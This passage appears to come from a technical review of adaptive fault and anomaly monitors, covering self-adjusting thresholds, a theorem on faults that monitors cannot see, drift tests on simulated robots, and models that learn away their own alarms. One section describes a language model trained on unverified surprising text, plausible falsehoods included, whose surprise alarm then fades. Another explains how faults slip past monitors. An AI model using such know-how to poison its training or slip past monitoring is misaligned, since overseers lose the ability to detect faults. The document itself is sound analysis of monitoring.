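Even slower faults require a longer window. If the fault grows at 0.0005 per event, a window of 1,600 events contains 16 extra alarms on average, which is five true standard deviations. An operator who calculated the standard deviation with the binomial formula would need a window of 8,100 events, even with a limit of only three standard deviations. If the fault grows half as fast, the 1,600-event window has to double and the 8,100-event window has to quadruple.

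The speed of a fault matters more than its final size. With a binomial limit and a window of 400 events, Atarmla's detector caught 3% of the faults that added 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate and stopped at 4 standard deviations, and 12% of those that went on to 16. When faults added 3.5 points, it caught all of them at both sizes. Size made a large difference only between these two rates. At 2.5 points, the detector caught 40% of the smaller faults and 97% of the larger ones, because a longer rise gave it more chances to catch them.

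An easier way to find the slow fault is to record the threshold. While the alarm rate stays at 11%, the threshold climbs by 8, about 70 times its normal standard deviation. An operator who sees only the alarms could easily overlook the fault, but it would be visible in a plot of the threshold.

The figure of 3.2 alarms assumes independent scores. Real scores often cluster, so an operator should measure the normal variation on healthy data before setting a limit.

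Keeping the alarm rate steady also distorts some individual decisions. A threshold fixed at exactly the right level would produce independent alarms, 80 ± 8.5 in 800 events. To keep the count within ±3.2, the self-adjusting threshold repeatedly moves away from that level, up after a chance run of alarms and down after a quiet spell. With the settings used here, about 1.6% of events get a different decision than they would under the fixed threshold.

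Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that any method that guarantees its alarm rate too tightly makes more errors when the world is stable. They count how often, over T events in a stable world, a monitor disagrees with an ideal threshold. This number grows at least as fast as √T because the monitor has to learn the right threshold from data. A monitor can keep to √T growth while guaranteeing, for any sequence of scores, an alarm rate within some constant times 1/√T of the target. With any tighter guarantee, the disagreements grow faster. A constant gain gives a guarantee of order 1/T, but the disagreements then grow in proportion to T, so they never become rare. Gui and colleagues propose setting the threshold by rank and overriding it only when the alarm count is about to leave the permitted range.

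### The blind set

A rising threshold shows that the scores have risen, but the cause may be harmless. Atarmla's theorem describes when no analysis of the scores can determine whether it is. The theorem appeared earlier with constant drifts between −1 and +1, but the general proof covers any class of tolerated drifts.

Tolerating a class means that for every drift in it, a healthy system sets off an alarm with probability at most α. Take any two drifts from the class, A and B, and suppose the fault happens to equal A − B. If it occurs while the benign drift is B, the scores are

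B + (A − B) + noise = A + noise

A healthy system with drift A produces the same scores with the same probabilities as the faulty system. The monitor raises an alarm in the healthy system with probability at most α, so the same limit applies in the faulty system.

The blind set consists of all differences between two tolerated drifts. Suppose the monitor must tolerate any drift that starts at zero and changes by at most 0.001 standard deviations per event. A fault that grows by 0.002 per event can then stay hidden, because if the benign drift falls by 0.001 per event at the same time, the scores rise by only 0.001 per event, which is within the tolerated speed. After 16,000 events, the fault has reached 32 standard deviations, but the scores still look like those of a healthy system with a tolerated drift.

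In general, the blind speed is exactly twice the tolerated speed v. Any fault with a speed of up to 2v is the difference between two tolerated drifts, one equal to half the fault and the other to minus half of it. A faster fault can't be split this way, because two drifts that each change by at most v per event can't move apart by more than 2v per event.

Faults up to speed v can go undetected even when there is no benign drift, because they look like benign drift. Faults between v and 2v can go undetected only while a benign drift is moving in the opposite direction. If such drifts are rare, a monitor that gives up its guarantee for them may detect more faults on average. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't rule this out.

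Atarmla also gives a limit on what a monitor can achieve just outside the blind set. Suppose a monitor must tolerate any constant drift between −1 and +1, and a fault moves the scores to a constant 1.1. After 100 events, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm probability can detect this fault with at most 48% probability. The limit rises with more events, and by 2,500 events it no longer restricts the monitor. For drifts of limited speed, it is still unknown whether any method can reliably detect faults only slightly faster than 2v.

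The class of tolerated drifts should come from knowledge about the world, such as how fast a sensor ages, but Atarmla warns that the adaptation gain can end up defining it instead. Suppose an operator treats any alarm rate between 9% and 11% as normal. With a gain of 0.05, the threshold absorbs every drift of up to 0.0005 per event without attracting attention. If a certification body declares all such drifts normal and requires later checks to tolerate them, faults of up to 0.001 per event become invisible to every compliant check. Lowering the gain narrows this blind set, but the threshold then takes longer to correct itself after a legitimate change. Atarmla recommends that certificates for adaptive monitors state the tolerated drifts and the blind set next to the false-alarm rate.

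A second single-author preprint, *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), derives a related limit for faults that affect only some events. The limit applies to monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs without ever receiving labels. Suppose 5% of events are outliers that look exactly like the most unusual 10% of normal events. A monitor that flagged everything in this range would flag the outliers plus a tenth of the other 95%, or 14.5% of all events. But the same stream could come from a healthy system whose normal events have drifted, and then all of these alarms would be false. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10% in that case, the monitor may flag only 10/14.5, or 69%, of the events in this range, so it can catch at most 69% of the outliers.

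In tests with various shares of outliers, Balachandran's own method kept a median of 67% of the detection rate of a monitor with the correct threshold. Losing a third of those detections is much less serious than missing nearly everything, as happened in Atarmla's blind set. The loss is smaller because these outliers are more extreme than most normal events in either world, so flagging the extreme events still finds many of them.

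### Faults that arrive with an update

The blind-set proof also applies to model updates, which Atarmla doesn't discuss. The short derivation below follows from the theorem but is not a published result. It holds only if the update and the fault each add the same amount to every score.

Suppose an operator installs a new version without knowing how much it will lower the scores. The monitor must then tolerate a drop of any size on that date. If the improvement lowers the scores by 3 and a fault raises them by 2, the scores drop by 1, just as they would after a healthy update with an improvement of 1. A monitor that seldom raises an alarm after healthy updates will therefore seldom raise one here.

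The fault could be a regression in the new model, or a bearing in the monitored machine that failed on the same night as the update. Either way, the operator sees lower scores and concludes that the update was a modest success. With an adaptive threshold, even the drop in scores soon stops affecting the alarm record. A drop of 1 leads to 20 fewer alarms than usual before the alarm rate returns to 10%.

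An operator who knows the date of the update can treat a sudden shift on any other day as suspicious, but still doesn't know how far the scores should have dropped on the day of the update. A fault that day is visible if it raises the scores by more than the improvement lowers them, because an improvement alone can't raise scores. For example, if the improvement lowers the scores by 1 and the fault raises them by 2, they rise by 1.

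The operator can detect smaller faults by predicting the improvement. If tests before installation show that it lies between 2.5 and 3.5, a drop of only 1 is a clear warning. The largest fault that can go unnoticed is then 1, the width of the range, and only if the true improvement is 3.5. But if a regression also affects the test events, the predicted improvement already includes the regression's effect, and the drop after installation will match the prediction.

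Running the old version alongside the new one would reveal the failing bearing. Installing the new version doesn't change the old version's scores, so the bearing still raises them by 2. A regression in the new version wouldn't change those scores either, so the operator would need labelled events to find it.

Real updates and faults rarely add the same amount to every score, which usually makes the operator's task easier. If a regression affects only one kind of event, the scores for those events stand out from the others. For the machine that makes 10% odd parts, the score of a single odd part was enough to distinguish a bad update from a bad batch, even though the average surprise was the same in both cases.

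### Information from outside the scores

In Atarmla's proof, the healthy and faulty systems produce the same scores, but an inspection can still tell them apart. A technician who puts a known weight on an industrial scale learns at once whether the reading is off, however slowly the error has grown. Jadhav and colleagues' robot monitor uses outcomes in a similar way, adjusting its threshold only after successful attempts, so correctly recorded failures can't raise the threshold.

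Physical knowledge also helps, because it can narrow the class of drifts the monitor has to tolerate. If engineers know that a sensor ages by at most 0.0001 standard deviations per event, the blind speed is 0.0002, and the fault that grew by 0.0005 per event is no longer in the blind set.

Atarmla does not settle how much occasional labels help, but even a few could reveal a slow fault sooner. Inspecting one event in every thousand would give 16 checks during the slow fault's 16,000 events, and the error would already have reached 2 standard deviations by the fourth check.

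## Does a threshold that never moves catch slow faults?

If an operator is worried that a moving threshold will adapt to a slow fault and hide it, they can fix the threshold using scores from before any fault. With Atarmla's settings, a threshold fixed at 1.28 would flag 39% of events once the slow fault had reached 1 standard deviation, whereas the self-adjusting threshold kept the alarm rate at 11%. With a fixed threshold, the alarm rate depends on the fault's size, however slowly it grew. But a harmless drift of the same size would raise just as many alarms, and experiments on robots show that a fixed threshold can still miss a fault or catch it too late.

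### Sudden changes and the error limit

Much of the evidence that a world model's prediction errors can reveal faults comes from sudden changes. Domberg and Schildbach tested stronger gravity, a defective elbow joint and a blow to a quadcopter. They also pushed a simulated lunar lander off course while its world model received only images. The model kept predicting a descent as the craft flew to the right, and the difference between the predicted and real images showed where the unexpected event had happened.

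They give no value for the error threshold that would trigger an emergency stop, no rule for choosing one and no false-alarm rate. The choice would be easy for the simulated quadcopter, because the error stayed below 0.25 in normal flight and rose above 0.5 after the push. For the robot arm, any threshold on the overall error low enough to catch the defective elbow would also have stopped the healthy arm. The defect raised the smoothed error to about 1.0, but the error had already peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was fetching its ball. The error in the predicted reward rose steeply after the defect and might have been a better signal.

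Some changes raised the average error too little to stand out from noise, although they were often clear in individual variables. The quadcopter's error, for example, is the average of the errors in 12 measurements. If those errors are independent and equally variable, a jump of three standard deviations in one of them raises the average by only about 0.87 (3/√12) of the average's own standard deviation.

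Domberg and Schildbach saw the same effect with a physical model car in their follow-up paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. When they put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, the car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The average prediction error barely rose, although the error in the predicted rotation speed had a clear peak.

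The follow-up also states a threshold rule, which computes a rolling mean and standard deviation of the errors and treats any error more than three standard deviations from the mean as a change. This threshold moves with the errors, so a slow fault can raise it. If the error rises in a straight line throughout the rolling window, the newest error is at most 1.73 standard deviations above the window's mean, apart from noise, because the rise also increases the standard deviation. Only noise, or a very steep rise that has just begun, would push the newest error past three standard deviations.

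### Slow drift in four simulated robots

*The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a preprint by Zhe Hong, tests whether fixed thresholds catch slow faults. Hong trained controllers for four simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) and, for each, a small network that predicts the next observation. Each episode ran for up to 1,000 steps. From step 300, Hong simulated a sensor fault by adding a growing error to the robot's velocity readings. With linear drift, the added error t steps after onset is ε × t. Hong tried 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 episodes per condition.

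Three types of detector compared the squared prediction error with a baseline from before the drift:

- The "Doubt Index" smooths the error and raises an alarm when it stays more than z baseline standard deviations above normal for W steps in a row.
- The variance detector raises an alarm when the errors in a 50-step window vary much more than they did in the baseline.
- The percentile detector compares unsmoothed errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline.

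For all four robots and all three detector types, the detection rate climbed from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of ε. The position of this boundary depended on the robot and on the detector's settings:

| Robot | Average squared error before drift | Boundary with the Doubt Index (ε) | Sensor error after 700 steps at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
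| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | The robot usually falls first |

Hong describes drift below the boundary as absorbed into normal variation. The last column, which follows from the drift formula, suggests a simpler explanation, that the episode ends before a slow drift produces a large enough error. Suppose a strict detector on HalfCheetah responds only when the sensor error reaches 2.8. A drift of 0.004 per step reaches that level at step 700, just as the episode ends. A drift of 0.002 would need 1,400 steps, so it counts as missed. If this explanation is right, doubling the length of the episodes would halve the boundary. Hong used the same length throughout, so the results can't show whether a missed drift was undetectable or only needed more time.

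Stricter settings delay detection more for some robots than for others. According to Hong's fitted formula, doubling z from 2 to 4 raises the boundary by about 35% for HalfCheetah and about 150% for Ant, whose normal errors include more extreme values. A formula fitted to all four robots together predicted the boundary poorly, and so did the world model's accuracy. Hopper, for example, had the smallest normal errors but the highest boundary.

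False alarms make the lowest boundaries hard to interpret. Hong treated ε = 0.0001 as practically no drift and measured the false-alarm rate there, but 0.0001 is also the lower end of Ant's boundary. The most sensitive Ant detectors may have been reacting to noise, or some of the supposed false alarms may have been real detections. On Walker2d, detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of episodes at this intensity. After a correction for these alarms, the boundary was about 0.002 for every Doubt Index setting.

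Engineers often use a running total of deviations to catch small, lasting shifts, as in the ship radio study. Hong tried a classical version, CUSUM, and got false-alarm rates above 95% even when there was no drift. Hong concludes that such methods don't suit world-model errors, because these errors aren't stable even in normal operation. But the ship radio study reached workable rates by setting the threshold from recorded scores, and Hong doesn't report the CUSUM settings, so Hong's result is weak evidence against the whole method.

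A fault that stops growing just below a fixed threshold may never raise an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues show a simulated robot arm with worn fingers, a defect its camera can't detect. A frozen monitor's risk score peaked at 0.71, just under the threshold of 0.73, and the attempt failed without an alarm. A monitor that kept learning raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds. Jadhav and colleagues selected this case to illustrate the mechanism and don't present it as typical.

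### A robot that fell before the alarm

A fixed threshold can be too slow even for a fast fault. Hopper, a robot that balances on one leg, was tested with a drift of ε = 0.05, well above the boundary in the table. It fell about 25 steps after the drift began, when the sensor error had reached only 1.25 and no detector had fired. With much larger drifts, the detectors fired in time.

Hong attributes the lack of alarms to the detectors' need for about 50 steps of data after onset. That fits the variance detector, whose window is 50 steps long, but the percentile detector needs only five steps. If it also raised no alarm, the prediction error must have stayed low until shortly before the fall.

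Hopper also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so some of the falls at higher intensities were unrelated to the fault. Hong calls this failure "fundamentally unmonitorable" from inside the agent and recommends external monitoring. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these detectors could not warn in time using this prediction error. It did not test, for example, a direct check on the robot's posture.

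### Larger world models, same boundary

One of Hong's experiments bears directly on what happens to a threshold when the predictive model improves. Hong trained world models of three sizes for each robot and repeated the linear drift test. For HalfCheetah, the average squared error before the drift fell with every increase in size:

| Units per hidden layer | Average squared error before drift |
|---|---|
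| 128 | 0.254 |
| 512 | 0.163 |
| 1,024 | 0.145 |

The boundary barely moved. Hong attributes this to the Doubt Index being a z-score relative to each model's own baseline. A better model's normal errors are smaller and vary less, so the same number of standard deviations corresponds to a smaller error.

This explanation is incomplete. If only the normal errors shrank and the drift still added the same amount to the squared error, the drift would stand out more. The better model would then catch slower drifts, just as the better sensor model in the earlier example caught more faults after its threshold was reset. For the boundary to stay the same, the errors caused by the drift must shrink in the same proportion as the normal ones. That could happen if the larger network also predicts the drifting readings better, but Hong did not measure this separately.

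Alternatively, the boundary may have moved too little to notice. From the smallest model to the largest, the squared error fell by 43%. If the drift's contribution grows with the square of ε, and the baseline standard deviation falls by the same percentage as the average, the boundary should drop by 24%. Hong's 16 intensities are spaced by a factor of about 1.8 on average, but are closer together near the expected boundaries. The paper doesn't report the boundary for each model size, so readers can't check this.

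The result suggests that an operator can keep the same limit, say three standard deviations, across model versions as long as each version gets a fresh baseline. A raw limit would not have carried over as well. If the limit scales with the average squared error, one set for the smallest model would be about 75% too high for the largest. The result also suggests that a lower average error does not necessarily mean better detection.

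Hong did not test such a stale limit, or a model replaced during operation while the old baseline stayed in use. The capacity test covered only linear drift and small networks that predict body measurements, so it can't show whether the boundary would stay the same after a much larger improvement, or for a model that predicts images.

### Did the thresholds absorb the drift?

Atarmla cites Hong's missed drifts as an example of a self-adjusting monitor absorbing drift, and derives the boundary from how fast a threshold can follow the scores.

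Hong's detectors use fixed means, variances and percentiles, computed from the steps before the drift. The Doubt Index includes a moving average, but it smooths the current error and doesn't change the baseline. The detectors have no adaptation gain that could set a maximum speed for the threshold. A lasting error above the threshold would keep raising alarms.

The misses therefore need another explanation, such as prediction errors that grew too little before the episode ended. Hopper's fall also doesn't illustrate the blind-set theorem, because Hong's detectors did not have to tolerate any drift. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments. Atarmla's account of absorption fits the rolling baseline in Domberg and Schildbach's follow-up better than Hong's fixed baseline.

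### Is periodic drift invisible?

Hong's strongest claim is that no detector can catch periodic drift. In the test of periodic drift, the sensor error followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, and the detection rate was indistinguishable from zero for every robot, detector type and intensity.

The comparison with linear drift is unequal because ε is the amount added at every step in the linear formula but the height of the wave in the periodic one. At ε = 0.01, the linear error reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the periodic error never exceeds 0.01. The mean square of the linear error over those steps is about 327,000 times as large as that of the periodic error. Even at its fastest, the periodic error changes only a sixteenth as much per step as the linear error, which changes at a constant rate.

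Hong supports the claim with a spectral analysis of HalfCheetah at this intensity, in which the prediction error had 201.6 times its baseline power under linear drift and 0.8 times under periodic drift. This comparison can't show whether the shape of the drift matters, because the two disturbances differed so much in size. A fair test at ε = 0.01 would need a wave with a height of 7 to match the linear drift's peak, or 5.7 to match its mean square, but the largest wave Hong tried had a height of 0.5.

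That largest wave is more informative. A linear drift needs ε of about 0.0007 to reach 0.5 by the end of the episode. For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, this value is towards the lower end of the boundary range, so many settings would also have missed a linear drift of that size. For Ant, some settings caught linear drifts that never reached 0.5, which suggests that periodic drift may really be harder to detect there. But a linear drift stays near its maximum at the end of an episode, while a wave keeps returning to zero. False alarms also make the lowest Ant boundaries doubtful.

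Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle. They would cancel in an average of the sensor errors, but the detectors use the squared prediction error, which deviations in either direction can increase. Hong also says the world model absorbs the oscillation into its predictions, but the procedure as described doesn't update the model during an episode, so the model could not have learned the oscillation.

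### How surprise rises with sensor noise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* found that a world model's surprise grew in proportion to the noise added to an agent's sensors. In this 2026 experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested DreamerV3 agents in simulated driving and robot navigation, with 15,000 steps at each noise intensity. They measured Bayesian surprise, not Shannon surprise.

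If surprise depends only on the current amount of noise, a camera that degrades over a year would cross a fixed threshold at the same noise level as one that fails overnight. Zollicoffer and colleagues held the noise constant during each measurement, so they did not test a slowly worsening sensor. Their noise types included random pixel errors in both directions, which makes it less plausible that symmetric disturbances cancel out. However, a smooth wave is easier to predict than random noise, so slow oscillations may still be hard to detect.

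The paper's fixed limit of five standard deviations applies to a different score, the reconstruction loss. When a camera image's loss exceeds the limit even after noise removal, the agent ignores the image and acts on the world model's own prediction. With several sensors, the agent needs no limit and instead searches for the combination with the lowest surprise. This works as long as at least one sensor is working correctly, which was true in every test.

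Driving performance did not fall as steadily as surprise rose. The paper's appendix reports that, in tests with random pixel noise and unstable brightness, ignoring the most surprising cameras compensated for mild noise, but stronger noise caused sharp drops in performance, particularly at the fourth intensity level on a four-lane road. A threshold chosen from surprise alone could therefore fall above or below the level at which driving becomes unsafe. To set it properly, an operator would have to measure both surprise and driving performance at each noise level.

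## What happens when the model learns from the events that surprised it?

A monitor can stop detecting a fault even if its threshold never moves. If the predictive model trains on faulty readings, it learns to predict them, and their surprise scores fall to normal levels. A self-adjusting threshold can hide the same fault in a different way, by rising to meet the high scores.

### A running mean that learns a fault

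A very simple learning model predicts that the next reading will equal a running mean of the earlier ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, it makes this update after each reading:

new mean = old mean + 0.1 × (reading − old mean)

Suppose that normal readings average 0 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.58 units gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A fault then adds 4 units to every reading. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n updates the average error is 4 × 0.9ⁿ:

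| Updates since the fault began | Average error (units) | Chance that the next reading raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 42% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1% |

The fault causes about five extra alarms and then no more, although every reading is still 4 units too high. Under the alarm-counting rule, a log of the threshold would have exposed a slow fault, but here the threshold stays at 2.58 throughout. The fault appears instead in the model's mean, which has moved from 0 to 4. This shift is easy to see because the mean is a single number, but it would be much harder to see in the weights of a neural network.

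After someone repairs the fault, the model still predicts readings of 4. The healthy readings now produce errors of −4 and set off a similar burst of alarms.

A slow fault may not noticeably raise the alarm rate. If the fault grows by 0.01 units per reading, the average error settles at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 units, and the alarm rate stays at about 1% even after 400 readings, when the fault has reached 4 units.

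Learning hides the faults that the model can learn to predict, but the running mean can't learn to predict a fault that makes the readings erratic without changing their average. If such a fault triples the standard deviation of the errors, 39% of readings raise an alarm, and further training doesn't lower that share.

### A language model that checks what it reads

The running mean is updated with every reading, including wrong ones. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) proposes a method in which a language model checks surprising text before training on it, to let the model keep learning from documents after its release.

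The method averages the surprise per token over each passage. The average was 1.25 nats for 20 passages about things the model already knew and about 2.2 for 40 unfamiliar passages. Choi set the threshold at 1.65. Half of the unfamiliar passages described real discoveries published after the model's training data ended, and the other half were plausible falsehoods. All 40 exceeded the threshold, and none of the familiar passages did. But the discoveries and the falsehoods had almost identical scores, so surprise alone couldn't separate them.

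For each flagged passage, the model therefore writes a series of questions and answers. Some cover background facts, some test each causal step the passage describes, and some test what would follow if the passage were true. The model then judges, without seeing the passage, whether each answer is consistent with its existing knowledge. If an answer about a causal step or a consequence fails, the series ends, and the question-answer pairs that passed before it become training data.

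This check hardly distinguished true passages from false ones. Of the 20 discoveries, 14 passed every question, and so did 13 of the 19 falsehoods that Choi could test. Every passage passed at least one question, which was enough to enter training. A setting in the training algorithm was supposed to give passages that passed more questions a stronger effect, but switching it off made no detectable difference.

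The model showed no sign of believing the falsehoods after training. It answered 42.1% of direct questions about them correctly before training and between 42.1% and 52.6% afterwards, depending on the settings. These percentages match a test of 19 questions, so the largest improvement is two questions, which is too little evidence to show that the method is safe.

After three passes over the training data, the average surprise of the 20 discoveries had fallen from 2.18 to 1.99 nats, and four of them had dropped below the alarm threshold of 1.65. Choi calls the method "self-extinguishing" for this reason and presents this as an advantage, which it is when the passage is true. The measurement covers only the discoveries, but the falsehoods went through the same training and could presumably fall below the threshold too.

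The alarm stops because the model has seen the passages' wording, whether or not their content is true, and not because of the check. The training data also included the passages' own text, and Choi found that without it, surprise fell too little to keep the model from flagging the same passages again.

The threshold stayed at 1.65 throughout. Choi acknowledges that the right value drifts as the model learns and leaves recalibration to future work. The results suggest that recalibration matters, because five passages the model had never trained on also became 4.9% less surprising. If surprise on the familiar passages fell by the same percentage, a recalibrated threshold would be about 1.57. Two of the four silenced discoveries, at 1.62 and 1.63, would then still raise an alarm, and a third would be right at the threshold.

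### A predictor that learns from every frame

An underwater robot that films for hours can't send all its video to the surface, so it needs to pick out the interesting moments. *DINO-Explorer* (Jin, Lessa and colleagues, 2026) does this with prediction error. A frozen image model turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and a small network predicts the next list from the previous 50. Each frame's score combines the squared error between the predicted and actual lists with a measure of how much they differ in direction. After every frame, the system updates the small network's weights to reduce that score, without checking whether the frame was normal.

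Jin and colleagues claim that these updates let the predictor follow gradual drift while staying highly sensitive to brief anomalies. This is plausible for sudden events, because the first frame of a sediment cloud produces an error before the network can learn from it. But a lens that clouded slowly would give the network time to adapt. The threshold also adapts, because it is set 2.5 standard deviations above the average score of the last ten seconds.

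The test used 178 minutes of video from oyster restoration surveys in the North Sea. Fifteen reviewers first marked notable events without seeing the system's alarms. They then watched clips of the alarms that fell outside the events they had marked, and accepted or rejected each alarm.

| Measure | Reviewers' own marks only | After they had also judged the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed events that the system flagged | 47.5% | 78.8% |
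| Alarms that matched an agreed event | 11.8% | 56.8% |

The second column is more favourable partly because reviewers could add events they had missed if the system had flagged them, but could not add events that both had missed.

The test reveals little about learning, because a simpler method with no predictor did about as well as the full system. This method, which just measures the difference between consecutive frames, flagged 48.2% of the events the reviewers had marked themselves, slightly more than the full system. On a combined measure of missed events and false alarms, based on alarms the reviewers had confirmed, it scored 59.5%, against 62.2% for the full system. Comparing consecutive frames is poorly suited to detecting slow changes, so the simpler method's good result suggests that scores depended mostly on detecting sudden ones.

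The system's clearest advantage came from accounting for the robot's own movement, which cut false alarms by 45.5%. Jin and colleagues did not compare the learning predictor with a frozen copy or add a slow fault to the video, so their claim that the system can follow drift and stay sensitive remains untested.

### Which errors can learning remove?

If a monitor could separate entropy from divergence while running, it could be used to predict which errors should disappear as the model learns. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) estimates this split for prediction errors, but to guide an agent's exploration rather than to detect faults.

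An agent that seeks out large prediction errors can get stuck watching noise, because noise never becomes predictable. Bhaskara and Wang therefore train a second network, the "critic", to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The agent's reward is

reward = current error − critic's estimate of the remaining error

The critic learns from the error that remains after each update of the main model. Predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting the event itself, so the critic can become accurate before the main model does.

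They tested this on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half the cells the picture never changed, and in the other half it was random on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error for a whole picture can't fall below √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. The critic came within 5% of this figure after 400 of 35,000 steps.

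An agent rewarded for raw prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random cells, and its model ended with an average error of 7.11 on the fixed pictures. The error was 1.86 for an agent with the critic, 2.35 for one that moved at random, and 1.74 for one that knew the true noise level. Bhaskara and Wang say they have not yet tested the method beyond this small grid.

A monitor could score readings by the same difference, which would avoid alarms about ordinary noise. But a critic that keeps learning could hide the one kind of fault that the running mean couldn't. If a worn part makes readings erratic, the critic learns the new noise level and subtracts it, so the score falls back to zero. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the critic also treats any pattern too complex for the main model to learn as noise. An operator using this score would also need to record the critic's estimate,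 because a rise in that estimate would be the remaining sign of such a fault.

### Do new data still teach anything?

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, judge a batch of data by what it adds to our knowledge of how a system's output depends on its input. Mutual information measures, in nats, how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. If the output is a digit from 0 to 9, with each digit equally common, and the input fully determines it, the mutual information is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. If the input and output are unrelated, it is zero.

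Mutual Information Surprise is the change in the estimated mutual information when m new observations join n old ones. Even in a stable system the estimate tends to rise as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues prove that if the true mutual information hasn't changed, the surprise lies within these bounds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

ln(n + m) − ln n ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m)/(n + m)

This version assumes that n is much larger than m but much smaller than the number of possible inputs and outputs. When observations far outnumber the K possible outputs, the first part becomes (K − 1)/n − (K − 1)/(n + m).

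A result below the lower bound means the new data are repetitive or noisier, or the system has changed. A result above the upper bound can mean less noise, a discovery or overly aggressive exploration. The estimate comes directly from the recorded data, so retraining a predictive model can't lower it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system whose output is the last digit of its input. Each test began with 100 observations of inputs between 0 and 30, with ρ = 0.1:

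| New data | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Within the bounds |
| The same observation (input 7, output 7) 100 times | Below |
| Inputs from 30 to 100, outputs replaced by random digits | Below |
| Inputs from 30 to 500, each far from all earlier ones | Above |
| Same inputs as before, with the rule replacing initially random outputs | Above |
| Inputs above 30, outputs lowered by 10 | Above |

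In the third test, the inputs were new but the outputs were pure noise, so there was nothing to learn. Mutual Information Surprise fell below its lower bound. Shannon surprise for single events fluctuated without a clear trend, and its running total grew without limit.

The bounds are wide when there are few observations. If the first 100 contain each digit ten times, the formula doesn't flag the repeated observation until the 96th repeat. A monitor that relied on the formula would be slow to detect a stuck sensor.

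The same formula can miss the constant fault of 4 units. Suppose that after 100 normal observations the fault adds 4 to every output, while the inputs stay as they were. After 100 faulty observations, the estimate has fallen by 0.42 nats, but the lower bound is about −0.58, so the formula misses the fault. With 1,000 normal observations, the formula would detect the fault after about 50 faulty ones. These figures assume perfectly even data, but they show how much the method depends on a long record of normal operation.

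In the last test in the table, Wang and colleagues count the lowered outputs as a discovery, but a sensor that reads 10 units too low for inputs above 30 would produce the same data. An operator who saw this result would know that something new had happened, but would still have to find out whether it was a fault.

Their recommended response to a changed relationship could even lead the system to learn the fault. The system splits into two branches, one with the old data and one with the new, and both keep collecting observations. The system then discards whichever branch first registers another surprise of this kind. If the fault persists, further observations will match the new branch and contradict the old one, so the system will tend to discard its record of normal operation.

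When a system really is changing, this is the right response. In a simulated pollution map where a new source appeared every 50 frames, the method reduced the average error of four sampling strategies by 24% to 76%. It also easily beat a rule that discarded old data whenever total Shannon surprise exceeded 2.3 nats, but that rule was a weak comparison because surprise adds up even when nothing is wrong. In the sensor example, the better model averages 1.42 nats per normal reading, so its total would usually pass 2.3 after two or three readings.

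### Keeping flagged data out

An operator could try to stop the model from learning faults by excluding every flagged reading from training. With the running mean, this only slows the learning. At first, 8% of the faulty readings still fall below the threshold by chance, and each of these moves the mean towards the fault. As the mean moves, more faulty readings fall below the threshold. The average error takes roughly 40 to 50 readings to halve, compared with 7 when the model trains on everything.

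Excluding surprising readings from the reference can also cause runs of false alarms. If conditions change harmlessly and the monitor rejects the first reading, the reference stays out of date, so the monitor may reject the next reading as well. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured such runs in a monitor for jet engine maintenance.

A model predicts how many more flights, or "cycles", an engine can complete before it fails. Since this number should fall by one per cycle, the monitor takes the last k predictions it accepted, subtracts the cycles completed since each one, and uses the median as its reference. If a new prediction differs too much from this reference, the monitor sends it to a human planner. The monitor leaves rejected predictions out of later reference calculations so that a tampered sensor can't corrupt the reference.

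Suppose the history implies 80 remaining cycles, but the model has learned more about the engine and now predicts 65. With a threshold of 12.6 cycles, the monitor rejects the prediction. One cycle later, the history implies 79 and the model predicts 64. The gap is still 15, and it will remain 15 until the model changes its estimate again. With a threshold of 18.2, the monitor would have accepted the first prediction, and with k = 5 the median would have moved to the new estimate after three predictions.

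Arunkumar and colleagues first set the threshold by ranking individual scores, aiming for 5% false alarms. They calculated it as if the monitor had accepted every prediction. They then tested the monitor on 10,196 untampered readings from 100 simulated engines and found far more false alarms than planned when the history was short.

To correct this, they ran the complete monitor, including its rejections, over each engine's whole record and measured the share of readings it flagged. They widened the threshold until

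(sum of the engines' flagged shares + 1)/(number of engines + 1) ≤ 5%

This limits the expected false-alarm rate for a new engine if its whole record is exchangeable with the calibration records. The readings within a record may depend on each other in any way. Calibration requires at least 19 engines, because with 18 the left side is at least 1/19, or 5.3%.

| Accepted predictions in the history | False alarms before recalibration | False alarms after recalibration |
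|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The average hides large differences between engines. With a history of five, the engine at the 90th percentile had 33.4% of its readings flagged before recalibration and 8.4% afterwards. The guarantee covers only the average across engines, so an individual engine can still have more than 5% of its readings flagged.

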